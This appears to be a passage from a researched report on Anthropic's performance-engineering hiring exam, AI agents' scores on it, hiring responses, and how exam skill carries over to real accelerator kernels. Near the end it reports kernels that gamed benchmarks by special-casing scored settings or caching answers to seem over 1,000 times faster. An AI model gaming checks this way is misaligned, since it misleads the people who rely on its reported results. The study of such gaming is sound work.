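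*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* reports a final score of 1,218 cycles, reached in February 2026 with a fairly simple compiler. George Hotz is the programmer behind tinygrad, machine-learning software that already compiles neural networks for many kinds of chip. He extended it to produce instructions for the exam's chip and got 1,340 cycles from what he called a "fairly generic" addition. The code from this general-purpose compiler ran slightly faster than the best program that Claude Opus 4.5 had written specifically for the exam.

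The best evidence of what a person can do largely without AI is another Hacker News comment, from someone who had taken the exam while interviewing at Anthropic. The commenter reported reaching 1,112 cycles after a week of evenings, working mostly by hand and before Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out. The comment is anonymous and can't be verified, and the commenter didn't specify which version of the exam they took. But 1,112 is 18% below 1,363, which fits Anthropic's statement that the best human was substantially ahead. If the comment is accurate and the scores are comparable, Anthropic's undisclosed record is 1,112 or lower.

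In February 2026, Cawley outlined how to get below 1,000 cycles, so all of these people still had room to improve. The outline did not include a finished program.

### Four agents and a shared folder

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) gives the fullest account of a newer model working on the exam. It compares two ways of organizing the work of Claude Opus 4.6, which had no internet access.

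One was OpenEvolve, the evolutionary software that an outsider had earlier tried with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenEvolve uses a fixed rule to select which earlier programs to show the model, and the model can't choose when to test an idea. In CORAL, the researchers' own system, the model works as an agent in Claude Code and chooses which earlier attempts to study, what to test and when to submit a program for scoring.

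OpenEvolve, a fixed search, reached 2,740 cycles in 363 scored attempts, 12 of which improved on the best score so far. It never came near the 2,048-cycle floor. Using the same model, a single CORAL agent reached 1,350 cycles in 56 attempts, 24 of which were improvements, and four CORAL agents working at the same time reached 1,103 cycles in 596 attempts.

The four agents did not send each other messages. They shared a folder with three kinds of content:

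- every program that any agent had submitted, with its score,
- notes on what had worked, what had failed and why,
- "skills", which are reusable scripts and procedures.

One note describes how an agent cut the program from 1,187 cycles to 1,181. In the two rounds when all the inputs are at the root, the agent moved the XOR from the vector units, which were the bottleneck, to the scalar units, which had spare capacity. According to the note, the same change one level further down made the program slower, because the XOR there has to wait for a select and splitting it into eight operations complicates the schedule. Another agent could read this and avoid repeating the failed experiment.

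The agents made good use of each other's work. In 36% of attempts, an agent started from another agent's program. Those attempts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced about two-thirds of new records. Writing notes and skills also helped an agent working alone. When Qu and colleagues prevented this, the agent's best score was 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350.

CORAL also interrupts an agent after five attempts in a row without progress, and instructs it to diagnose why it is stuck and try something fundamentally different. Claude Opus 4.5 had stopped at a similar plateau until Hume intervened. CORAL automates part of that intervention, and it supplied the other part from the start by including the best known score, about 1,363, in the task description.

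Qu and colleagues found that four cooperating agents did better than the best of four agents working separately, and concluded that the gain did not come merely from extra computing power. That is less certain than they suggest, because the team made 596 attempts, while four separate runs as long as the published one would have made about 224 in total. The researchers ended a run after 100 attempts or two hours without improvement, so a team that kept finding small savings also kept running. Cooperation clearly helped, but the extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

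### Newer models

Paradigm lists several model runs on its leaderboard for reference. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in a single four-hour session in Claude Code at the highest effort setting. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in three hours. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated work. Paradigm cautions that these are single runs and may not be reproducible.

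The Fable 5 run was more like a job applicant's sitting than Anthropic's launch result was. It was a single attempt that lasted as long as version 1 of the exam, and Paradigm doesn't mention selecting from parallel copies. The model scored 364 cycles below Claude Opus 4.5's best.

Newer models did not always do so well. In the AEvo experiments, published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone in Claude Code reached 1,615 cycles in the best of three runs, slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.5's two-hour harness score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working in Codex, the company's equivalent of Claude Code, had up to 100 rounds but found its best program, at 1,667 cycles, in the fourth. The researchers observed that coding agents often stop early when progress gets difficult, even if their instructions encourage a long search. When AEvo counted the rounds and revised the agent's instructions, GPT-5.4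 reached 1,138 cycles in 100 rounds, at about $1.23 a round, and 1,121 in 200.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, October 2026) reports the lowest score. Like CORAL, the system lets a coding agent direct its own search, but it stores every idea and attempt in a database the agent can query. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it writes down what it has learned and shuts down, and a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier reasoning takes over the database. According to the researchers, a long session anchors a model to its own earlier ideas.

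Claude Opus 5, set to low reasoning effort, reached 1,016 cycles in this system for $25 and 960 for $100. A repeat of the whole experiment ended at 1,010, so results can differ by at least 50 cycles between runs.

| Cycles | Model | Setup | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | one session | 3 hours | Paradigm |
| 1,667 | GPT-5.4 | Codex alone | 100 rounds | *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* |
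| 1,615 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code alone | 100 rounds | *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | repeated work | 48 hours | Paradigm |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | one Claude Code session | 3 hours | Paradigm |
| 1,350 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORAL, one agent | until progress stopped | Qu and colleagues |
| 1,121 | GPT-5.4 | AEvo | 200 rounds | *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* |
| 1,103 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORAL, four agents | until progress stopped | Qu and colleagues |
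| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | one Claude Code session | 4 hours | Paradigm |
| 960 | Claude Opus 5 | AgentDiscover | $100 | Farahbakhsh and colleagues |

The limits differ so much that the table is a poor ranking of models. GPT-5.4's score improved by about a third when AEvo managed its work, and Claude Opus 4.6's solution took about two and a half times as many cycles in OpenEvolve as in CORAL. But better models also make up for crude software. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with Claude Opus 5, which reached 1,174 cycles, while Claude Opus 4.6 had got no lower than 2,740.

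### Did the newer models already know the answers?

The newer models may have made that last improvement because they saw solutions or explanations in training. People have published solutions and detailed explanations of every important trick since January 2026, and a model that has read about replacing fetches with selections does not need to discover the idea. Farahbakhsh and colleagues turned off web search for this task, which stops a model from looking up a solution but not from remembering one. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about MirrorCode, its test in which models rebuild open-source programs. The models have probably seen the original code in training, which might inflate their scores.

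CORAL's result is the least exposed to this problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, weeks after it published the exam, so the training data probably predates nearly all of the write-ups. The model also had no internet access. Like any Claude model, it may have learned something from earlier leaks by applicants, but its score of 1,103 cycles is good evidence that a model can get far below 1,363 without having read the public solutions.

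Solutions had more time to reach the training data of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but the pattern of scores does not look like a model copying a program from memory. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 twice in each of five search systems, and the final scores ranged from 960 to 1,652 cycles. If the model could recite a program that runs in under 1,000 cycles, it should have done so early in most of the ten runs. Only one run got below 1,000, and its score was still falling after $75 of work. Claude Opus 4.7, also released after the exam was published, scored 1,615 cycles, which shows no sign of a remembered solution.

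All ten Claude Opus 5 runs finished well below 2,048 cycles, so the model found some way to avoid fetches every time, even in OpenEvolve. It may have worked out this main idea itself or remembered it from something it had read. If it remembered the idea, the scores would still reflect skill at scheduling, which accounts for much of the improvement from 2,048 cycles to 960, but they would be weak evidence of whether the model questions a false limit without help.

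### Does the human lead still stand?

The human lead that Anthropic reported in January 2026 has probably gone. The best model score was then 1,363 cycles, and models have since cut that by about 400. By April, four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had already slightly beaten the 1,112 cycles that the former interviewee reported. The undisclosed human solution would have to take fewer than 960 cycles to still be ahead.

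That is possible, because Cawley knew in February that scores below 1,000 were achievable and somebody may have sent Anthropic such a program before then. A large lead over 960 is much less likely. Even with 280 gathers replaced, the remaining loads take at least 928 cycles, and the chip has little capacity left for the extra work of replacing more. "Substantially" fairly described a lead over 1,363, but there may not be room below 960 for another lead that large.

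If the newer models had already seen solutions, that would weaken this conclusion only a little. They would be less impressive as problem-solvers, but their programs would be just as fast, and the people on the leaderboards have read the same write-ups.

A human lead is also becoming harder to interpret. Someone who enters Paradigm's leaderboard today can start by having Claude Fable 5 work on the problem for four hours, so they should do at least as well as the model alone. A top score from that entrant would show what the person and the model can do together, but the cycle count doesn't measure how much the person added.

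## How has hiring changed now that Claude can pass the exam?

The exam remained usable after Claude Opus 4 outscored most applicants. Claude Opus 4.5 was a bigger problem because, as Hume realized before its release, nearly every applicant would get their best score by giving Claude Code the files and waiting.

When applicants can use Claude, the exam can rank only those who improve on Claude's program. If Claude alone reached 1,800 cycles, for example, an applicant who would reach 1,900 without it and one who would reach 2,500 would both do better to submit Claude's program. Both would score 1,800, so Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. The strongest applicants could still improve on Claude Opus 4's program, but hardly anyone could expect to improve on Claude Opus 4.5's in two hours.

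The exam still had one small use, because an applicant who doubted the supposed memory limit could have prompted Claude to get past it, as Hume's hint did. But the exam would then have depended on a single insight, and the next model might get past the limit without prompting.

### The options Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. A ban is hard to enforce when applicants work unobserved on their own computers, and Hume also disliked the idea. People using AI still played a vital role in Anthropic's work, so he thought they should be able to distinguish themselves on an exam that allowed it. He was not ready to accept that people only have an advantage over AI on tasks longer than a few hours. But most of the work he saw left to engineers is hard to test in a short exam, which gives that view some support.

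Others suggested keeping the exam and requiring applicants to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. Hume thought Claude worked too fast for people to steer, so an applicant's best strategy might be to sit back and watch. An applicant might also clear the margin by running Claude several times and submitting the best program.

The remaining option was a new exam, but Hume worried that either Claude Opus 4.5 would solve it too or people would find it too hard to finish in two hours.

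### A problem from real work

Hume based the first attempt on one of the trickier kernels he had optimized at Anthropic. The kernel had to transpose data (turn rows into columns) in a TPU's two-dimensional registers without causing bank conflicts.

Chips often divide fast memory into banks, each of which can deliver one value per cycle. If a table has eight columns and each column is in its own bank, the chip can read a whole row in one cycle. But reading a column takes eight cycles, because all its values are in the same bank. A common fix is to shift each row one bank further than the row above it, which spreads each row and each column over all eight banks.

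Hume reduced the problem to a simpler one on a simulated machine, and Claude wrote the code for it in under a day. Claude Opus 4.5 then found an optimization he had not thought of. It transposed the whole computation rather than the data, presumably so that each step could use the data in the order it was already stored.

This would not have worked in the real kernel, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude made progress on the new version but missed the most efficient solution, and Hume thought it might work as the exam. To check, he tried again with "ultrathink", a Claude Code feature that lets the model reason for longer. This time Claude solved the problem, and its solution included the tricks for fixing bank conflicts.

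A model's failure at its ordinary settings is therefore weak evidence that the model can't pass an exam, especially since applicants can turn on longer reasoning too. Hume decided in hindsight that he had picked the wrong problem. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so Claude's training data contained plenty about both. Any exam that copies real work has this difficulty, because other people have usually had the same problem and written about it.

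### Puzzles unlike the job

For the second attempt, Hume looked for a problem strange enough that Claude's wider experience would help little. He chose puzzles in the style of Zachtronics, a studio whose games have players write programs for unusual, very limited machines. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, players spread a program over several chips, each of which holds about ten instructions and one or two numbers.

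Players get around such limits with tricks that would look odd in ordinary code. For example, a program may need to keep track of whether the last input was positive but have nowhere to store the answer. The player can write two versions of a loop, one that runs after a positive input and one that runs after a negative input, so the loop the chip is running shows which kind of input came last.

The new exam consists of several puzzles to be solved with as few instructions as possible from a tiny instruction set. Hume tried one medium-hard puzzle on Claude Opus 4.5, which failed. He then wrote more, and his colleagues confirmed that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model. He doesn't say whether he also tested it with longer reasoning or the harness, though longer reasoning had just enabled it to solve the transposition problem.

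Applicants get a check that their solution is valid, but no debugger or visualization of the running program. They can add print statements, or ask a model to build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. AI is still useful, then, and deciding how much time to spend on building tools is part of the test.

Claude has read about far more optimization problems than any engineer has. A new instruction set removes most of that advantage, because people and models both have to reason from the rules. Hume was betting that people would do this better. He was sad to give up the exam's realism but suspected that it was "a luxury we no longer have".

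Giving up realism also weakens the case for trusting the scores. Psychologists have found that samples of real work predict job performance fairly well, but Hume's puzzles hardly count as real work. *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about hiring junior engineers, points out that Google once used brainteasers in its interviews and that its head of people operations later admitted they predicted nothing. Hume's puzzles are much closer to programming than brainteasers are, and he reports that early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work, though he gives no figures. He also thinks luck may matter less than on the old exam, because missing one idea spoils only one of several independent puzzles.

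### Could newer models solve the puzzles?

Hume ended his January 2026 post by wondering how long the new exam would last. Anthropic does not seem to have published any newer model's score on it, but a similar set of puzzles provides good evidence. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 models played *TIS-100*, a Zachtronics game in which the player programs twelve processors, each with two registers and room for fifteen lines of code. The models had the game's manual, 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle, and one scored attempt at each.

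Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 55 puzzles. The game scores each program on how many cycles it takes and how many instructions and processors it uses, and players have competed on a public leaderboard for a decade. On 18 puzzles, at least one model wrote a program that no player's program had tied or beaten on all three scores at once. Three of these programs set outright speed records.

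The models were not better than the players overall. The two leading models scored about 78 on a scale where 100 means matching the players' records, and within days players had improved on most of the models' new programs. The models' training data may also have included players' solutions, although this can't explain programs that nobody had written before.

Anthropic's applicants have only two hours, though, while the *TIS-100* community had ten years to set its records. A model that comes this close to those records would probably beat most applicants on similar puzzles. Hume's instruction set is private and may be stranger than the one in *TIS-100*, but Claude Opus 4.5's failure is no longer a good reason to think the exam is safe from AI models.

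### An Anthropic manager drops coding interviews

In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews to applicants for his own team, as he explained in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026). According to *A proposal*, people often misreported this as a company-wide policy.

Rieseberg had found small coding exercises "a weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. He now sees no more point in an exercise in React (a library for building web pages) than in a quiz on assembly (the low-level code that compilers normally generate) because, he says, Claude is better at both.

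Rieseberg's claim is bolder than Hume's. The take-home failed because applicants could submit Claude's work as their own. Anthropic's rules keep AI out of live interviews unless the company says otherwise, so Claude's ability would not undermine those interviews if the skill they test still mattered on the job. Rieseberg thinks it matters much less. He writes that his most effective colleagues succeed however good they are at these tests, and that relatively new engineers are overtaking people who are probably better coders. These are one manager's impressions, and they may not hold for performance engineers, whose remaining work includes hard debugging.

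Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement for coding interviews. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. A prototype shows what someone chose to build, which matters more when building is easy. But candidates make prototypes unobserved and can use as much AI as they like, so a manager who sees only the result has much the same problem as Hume had.

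*A proposal* objects that people who hire for "hunger" and "taste" don't know what the words mean, and says "hunger" may be code for youth. It also cites research by Sackett and colleagues, in which interviews that asked everyone the same questions had a correlation of .42 with job performance, compared with .19 for free-flowing conversations. Rieseberg could meet part of this objection by judging every portfolio against the same written criteria. *A proposal* would instead give each applicant one language model that plays a customer and another to build with, and see who works out what the customer needs.

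### Should applicants work without AI?

Most applicants to Anthropic still have to show what they can do without AI. In July 2025, the company relaxed an earlier ban on AI in applications (Fortune, 2025). Applicants may now use Claude to polish a résumé they drafted themselves or to practise for an interview. In live interviews, Anthropic wants to see how they "think through problems in real time". The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests, so someone who had AI do the take-home would probably be found out later.

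Ewing (2026) presented the redesign as a cheating scandal in *Is Anthropic's 'Cheating' Scandal the End of the Coding Interview?*, but the old exam allowed candidates to use AI.

Many employers have responded by supervising their skills tests. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, reported by TechSpot, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test when people first applied. About 70% had moved their tests to supervised or in-person sessions to prevent AI use, though it is unclear from TechSpot's wording whether that means 70% of employers in the information sector or of all those surveyed.

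dein.fr's *Interviewing in the age of AI* makes the fullest case for this approach. It distinguishes foundational skills, such as reasoning and deep expertise, from instrumental ones that people can pick up quickly, and puts the use of AI in the second group. Companies should test the first, it argues, and AI makes them harder to see. The post compares writing ever harder take-homes to setting harder mental arithmetic while allowing calculators, and cites Hume's experience as a case study.

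The argument depends on whether people who are good without AI are also the ones who are good with it. Google principal engineer Jaana Dogan, replying to Rieseberg, said she learns more about people's coding skills by watching them work with coding agents. Google is testing such interviews for some entry-level and mid-level jobs in the United States. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Human-Led, AI-Assisted"... Google Allows AI Assistance in Developer Interviews*, applicants use AI to read, debug and optimize existing code, and interviewers assess their prompts as well as the results.

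Elicit, which makes AI research tools, doesn't allow AI in some basic coding tasks and conversations about past work, but wants applicants to use agents in its longer technical sessions. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes one applicant who spent the first ten minutes on a plan, chose which requirements to postpone, and noticed a gap in the specification that most others had missed. The applicant didn't finish everything but could explain every decision. Other applicants accepted the model's output without reading it.

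An employer who sees only the finished code can miss that difference. IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) describes interviews in which applicants could use any AI assistant, and about 20% of them could not explain how their own solutions worked.

Elicit also wrote a new take-home, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved it almost on the first attempt. Elicit calls this "the treadmill problem", in which an employer who makes a test just too hard for current models has to start again with every release. It prefers interviews that depend on priorities, taste and communication. Those should need replacing less often, but they may not solve the problem, since models can also get better at planning and at spotting gaps in a specification.

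LeadDev's *Think the technical interview is dead?* (2026) observes that larger firms have moved more slowly than small ones. Most interview rounds at Jane Street, the trading firm where Hume used to work, are still traditional coding interviews without AI. In summer 2026 the firm began giving some student applicants trial rounds on software design, checking code and working with language models. But Jane Street's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* says the firm is looking for good instincts about software and doesn't need a language model to assess them.

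Past work is harder to fake than a take-home, but it favours people who have had the chance to do something interesting. dein.fr rates presentations of past projects as weak evidence, because applicants can overstate their role and good speakers are not always good engineers. Trying people out on the job avoids these two problems. *A proposal* reports that Shopify has expanded its internship programme from about 100 people a year to more than 1,000, but calls the method slow, expensive and out of reach for start-ups.

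None of these employers seems to have published a comparison of the methods. dein.fr acknowledges having no data and calls a proper experiment almost impossible, partly because no company would risk turning away good applicants. A company could still give its recent hires one interview with AI allowed and one without, then check a year later which scores better matched their work. This study would leave out rejected applicants, but it would test the assumption the two sides disagree on.

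## Does skill on the exam carry over to real accelerator code?

The exam's chip exists only as a Python program, but performance engineers write kernels for real hardware, which is much messier. Cawley's *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* lists four well-known difficulties of compiler work that don't arise on the simulated chip.

One difference is control flow, meaning loops and branches. The exam's chip has a jump instruction, but the size of the task is fixed, so a candidate can write out every step in advance without loops or branches. A kernel that serves real users has to handle prompts of any length. Branches can also slow down a GPU, which runs its threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups that share instructions. If half a group takes one branch and half takes the other, the group has to run both in turn.

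Every instruction on the exam's chip takes one cycle. On a real chip, a multiplication typically takes several cycles and a load from main memory can take hundreds, so the programmer has to find enough other instructions for the chip to run in the meantime.

The exam also has few memory hazards, which occur when two operations use the same memory address and the result depends on which happens first. The tree never changes and the inputs never affect one another, so a scheduler can reorder loads and stores almost freely. On a GPU with thousands of threads, programmers insert barriers at which threads wait for one another. If they forget one, the kernel may work in most runs but occasionally give wrong results.

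Finally, the exam has no cache effects. A cache keeps copies of recently used data, so the same load can be fast or slow depending on what ran before it. People who time real kernels often empty the cache between runs to get repeatable timings.

Cawley assumed that the simulator leaves out other things too, and noisy timing is one of them. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, describe a kernel that they wrote with AI for a contest. On a cloud GPU it took 14.8 microseconds and the standard kernel took 29.3, so theirs looked almost twice as fast. In an official test, theirs was slower, taking 8.12 microseconds while the standard kernel took 6.55. Several conditions may have differed, and Shin and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled experiment. But anyone who relies on such a timing can spend days on the wrong improvement, and an exact cycle count removes that risk.

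Cawley still considered the exam an acceptable proxy, and pointed out that VLIW chips are more common in AI than many people realise. The exam keeps the central work of counting operations, finding the limiting unit and scheduling around it, but every omission makes the task simpler. A model that failed the exam would probably struggle with a real chip, but passing doesn't rule out failure on any of the difficulties above. In one case Hume saw, Claude's transposition shortcut worked in a simplified exam but would not have worked in the original kernel.

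### Anthropic's kernel and compiler tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a test in which the model had to speed up a slow kernel. Anthropic estimated that a person needs about one hour to make the kernel 4 times faster and about eight hours to make it 200 times faster. Claude's best attempt made it 252 times faster, and its average speedup passed the threshold of 100. No earlier Claude model had reached a speedup of 200.

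This test may be closely related to the hiring exam. Anthropic describes it only as a performance engineering challenge, but two variants it dropped were named "multicore" and "vec", which would suit version 1 of the exam, where candidates could use several cores. The test can't be identical to the published exam, where a 252-fold speedup would mean about 585 cycles, far below any known score. If the test used a simulated chip with several cores, it adds little evidence about real chips. Claude's 16.5-fold speedup of a program that trains a small language model is more useful evidence, because that program was written for ordinary processors. Anthropic equated the expert's fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work.

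The compiler test was harder. Claude had to write a compiler for a new and somewhat unusual programming language, given its specification and test cases. The compiler passed 93.7% of the basic tests but only 69.4% of the complex ones. The threshold was 90%, which Anthropic estimated would take a person 40 hours to reach. Strong candidates also write miniature compilers for the exam, but those only have to handle one program. Users couldn't rely on a general compiler that fails about three in ten complex tests, because it has to handle whatever they write.

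Anthropic has repeated the kernel test with newer models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a web page summarizing results from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives a 190-fold speedup for Opus 4.6 with the standard software and 399-fold for Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor, perhaps because Anthropic changed the software or how it chose among attempts, so figures from different system cards are hard to compare.

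### Kernels that run language models

Early in 2026, models usually lost to experts on real GPU kernels. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao et al., 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write its own versions of four kernels from FlashInfer, a library for running language models on GPUs. Experienced engineers had optimized FlashInfer's versions, and a score of 100 meant matching their speed. With OpenEvolve, the evolutionary software that also did poorly on the exam, Gemini averaged 27 after 120 attempts. With the paper's own software, also called K-Search, it averaged 56, a little over half the experts' speed.

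OpenEvolve evaluates each program by its score, so it can discard a good idea because the first version has a bug. K-Search separates ideas from code by having the model keep a tree of possible optimizations. The model rates how promising each one is, works on the best until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement, and then revises the tree based on the results. This helps with changes that bring an improvement only after several steps, such as rearranging data in memory before switching to vector instructions.

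K-Search did better on a kernel for predicting protein structures, which came from a public competition. Using GPT-5.2, it produced a version that ran in 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the fastest listed entry. Cao and colleagues timed the new version themselves because the competition had closed.

A contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, tested newer models on FlashInfer workloads, using Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Teams had 13 weeks for five kernels (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, *FastKernels*, 2026), much longer than a two-hour exam. In the full-agent mode, a team submitted an agent that had to reproduce its kernel from start to finish. In the agent-assisted mode, people could work with agents and submit the finished kernel.

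*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's entries for Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that some language models use in place of ordinary attention, came first in the full-agent mode and second in the assisted mode. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote every line of both entries. In the assisted mode, people mostly gave one-sentence directions about what to try next. The post says the assisted entry placed behind the full-agent one, but the organizers ranked the modes separately, so the two placings can't be compared.

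Shui, Ma and colleagues at Baidu (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*. They produced kernels in both ways and timed them on the same workloads. The table gives each kernel's speed as a multiple of FlashInfer's. "Prefill" is when a language model processes the prompt, and "decode" is when it generates the answer.

| Kernel | With human help | Fully automatic |
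|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (looks only at selected earlier tokens) | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Selecting the tokens for sparse attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| Gated DeltaNet, prefill | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts (sends each token to a few of many subnetworks) | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated DeltaNet, decode | 1.12 | 0.83 |

The kernels made with human help were faster in every case, and two of the automatic ones were slower than FlashInfer's. People supplied reference code, chose what to optimize and changed models or programming languages when progress stopped. But the automatic runs also used different search software, so the gap isn't due to human help alone. These are the team's own measurements, not official contest scores.

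*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with less human help. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced a mixture-of-experts kernel without anyone on the team writing, editing or reviewing its code. The kernel was officially 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, while the best entry in the assisted mode reached 1.68.

People redirected the agents when they got stuck. The agents kept making small adjustments after these had stopped helping, and sometimes threw out a good change because of an unrelated bug. They also searched too little for existing examples. Luo and colleagues found that people with even limited knowledge of the field could help the agents make progress again. Hume's hint had worked in much the same way, by changing what Claude thought was worth trying.

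People can miss a large change too. Shin and colleagues' final Gated DeltaNet kernel took 239 microseconds for prefill, while Shui and colleagues' took 52. Shin and colleagues made many small improvements to a method that processes tokens one at a time. The leading teams grouped tokens into chunks, which let them use the GPU's fast matrix units. On the exam, replacing fetches with selections is the same kind of change.

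### Why a single speed score can mislead

A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a model. If the kernel accounts for a tenth of the model's running time, a sixfold speedup of the kernel makes the whole model only about 1.09 times faster.

Oliaro and colleagues measured this effect by having five AI systems rewrite kernels from 11 models of various kinds. Tested on their own, the kernels from four of the systems ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the existing ones, depending on the system and kernel type. Inside complete models, the best overall speedup was 1.25 times, and when running language models, speed stayed within 6% of that with the existing kernels.

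Many of the new kernels also broke the models. The researchers installed 110 sets of kernels that had been correct and at least as fast as the originals in separate tests. Only 22 sets ran correctly without changes. Some kernels clashed with the software that compiles the whole model. Others crashed on input sizes that the separate tests had not covered, and some ran without an error but ruined the output.

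These failures changed the ranking. On the separate kernels, Claude Code matched or beat KDA, a system that uses the same Claude model with extra steps for planning and review. But KDA's overall score in complete models was three times as high. KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models after the researchers removed the faulty ones, while Claude Code's worked in six. The hiring exam tests one separate kernel, so it can't show this difference.

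A kernel may also be fast only under the conditions of the test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models optimize kernels for Apple GPUs. In each round, a model revised the current kernel, and the software kept the revision if it scored better. Gallego then ran the winning kernels under settings that were not used in the scoring. Of the 53 speed gains, 16 did not carry over.

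Most of the 16 kernels treated the scored settings as special cases and were slower, or gave wrong answers, under other settings. A few of these cases had innocent explanations, such as hardware that was already at its limit. Nobody had told the models to game the benchmark; selecting for the highest score was enough to produce the problem without any intent to cheat.

Luo and colleagues ran into a cruder version of this problem. Some early kernels appeared more than 1,000 times faster because they stored their answers and returned them when the same inputs came back. As with the altered tests that entrants sent to Anthropic, the high scores did not reflect better kernels.

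Candidates can legitimately do better on the exam by tailoring their programs to one fixed size. A product may need a kernel that works for many sizes, so a model that is excellent at exploiting fixed conditions has shown only part of the skill.

### When the hardware is unfamiliar

*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how well AI agents cope as hardware changes, using 99 kernels from four open-source collections run on Arm processors. These are general-purpose chips, not accelerators, but they also gain new instructions that programmers have to learn. An agent could compile, time or inspect its kernel up to 40 times in total, and did not know the exact input sizes used for scoring.

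On SVE, an established set of vector instructions, the best systems' kernels averaged 2.74 times the speed of those in ncnn and 1.95 times the speed of those in llama.cpp. Both are widely used libraries for running AI models. But the kernels from the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 0.70 times the speed of six that Arm's engineers had tuned by hand.

The difference depended largely on how much the experts had already optimized the code. In one llama.cpp kernel, the expert version was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' versions were typically six times as fast as the expert's. Where the experts had already made the code 25 to 29 times as fast, agents reached 57% to 69% of the experts' speed. A claim that AI "beats production code" therefore means little unless we know how well optimized that code was.

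Kernels from this kind of work can still speed up a complete model. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write 18 kernels for two small language models, which made the models process prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast and generate answers 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. These gains are larger than those Oliaro and colleagues found for language models, perhaps because Claude could tailor each kernel to one model, whereas llama.cpp's kernels have to work for many.

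Results varied much more on SME2, a newer Arm extension. It adds storage for two-dimensional tiles of numbers, along with instructions that build up a matrix product inside a tile. To use it well, a programmer has to reorganize the computation around tiles instead of rows. The table compares five models on the same six kernels, where 100% is the speed of Arm's expert version for each instruction set.

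| Model | SVE | SME2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 7% |

GLM-5.3 was the best of the five on SVE but fell to less than half that level on SME2. Claude Opus 4.8 maintained its performance, although its results varied widely between runs. It used the new tiles in 15 of its 18 final kernels, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.3 each used them in five and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one. On one matrix multiplication, Opus 4.8 used tiles and reached 94% of the expert's speed, while Sonnet 4.6 used older methods and reached 6%.

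Access to newer instructions could make an agent's code slower. On an Apple chip, GPT-5.6-luna's code reached 14% of expert speed when the agent had only the oldest vector instructions, and 8.5% when it also had the newer SME2 instructions. Giving it Arm's documentation raised its SME2 score, but mainly because it went back to the older instructions more often.

SVE2 adds instructions to SVE without changing the style of programming, and all four models tested on it did about as well as before, so novelty alone was not the obstacle. The exam's chip is probably closer to SVE2 than to SME2 in how it is programmed. Its exact design was new to Claude, but vector instructions and VLIW are decades old, and a short Python file describes the whole machine. Claude's success on the exam is therefore only weak evidence that it could handle a chip that requires a different style of programming.

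Nobody has published a comparison of the same models on the exam and on real kernels under matching conditions. In the few cases that overlap, exam results predicted failure better than success. Gemini 3 Pro with OpenEvolve stalled above 2,048 cycles on the exam and reached about a quarter of expert speed on FlashInfer's kernels. But Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, did slightly worse on the exam than Claude Opus 4.5 had in two hours, yet was one of the two models that wrote a winning contest entry.

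The November 2025 record correctly indicated the direction of progress, since agents were beating some expert GPU kernels about six months later. It was a poor guide to how much faster a complete model would run, or to how well agents would do on a chip with few good examples to learn from. Companies that adopt new accelerators early repeatedly work with such chips. Performance on them is also the hardest to test, because Huang and colleagues needed expert kernels for comparison and had only 20 for SME2.

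## How much of Anthropic's engineering work has AI taken over since?

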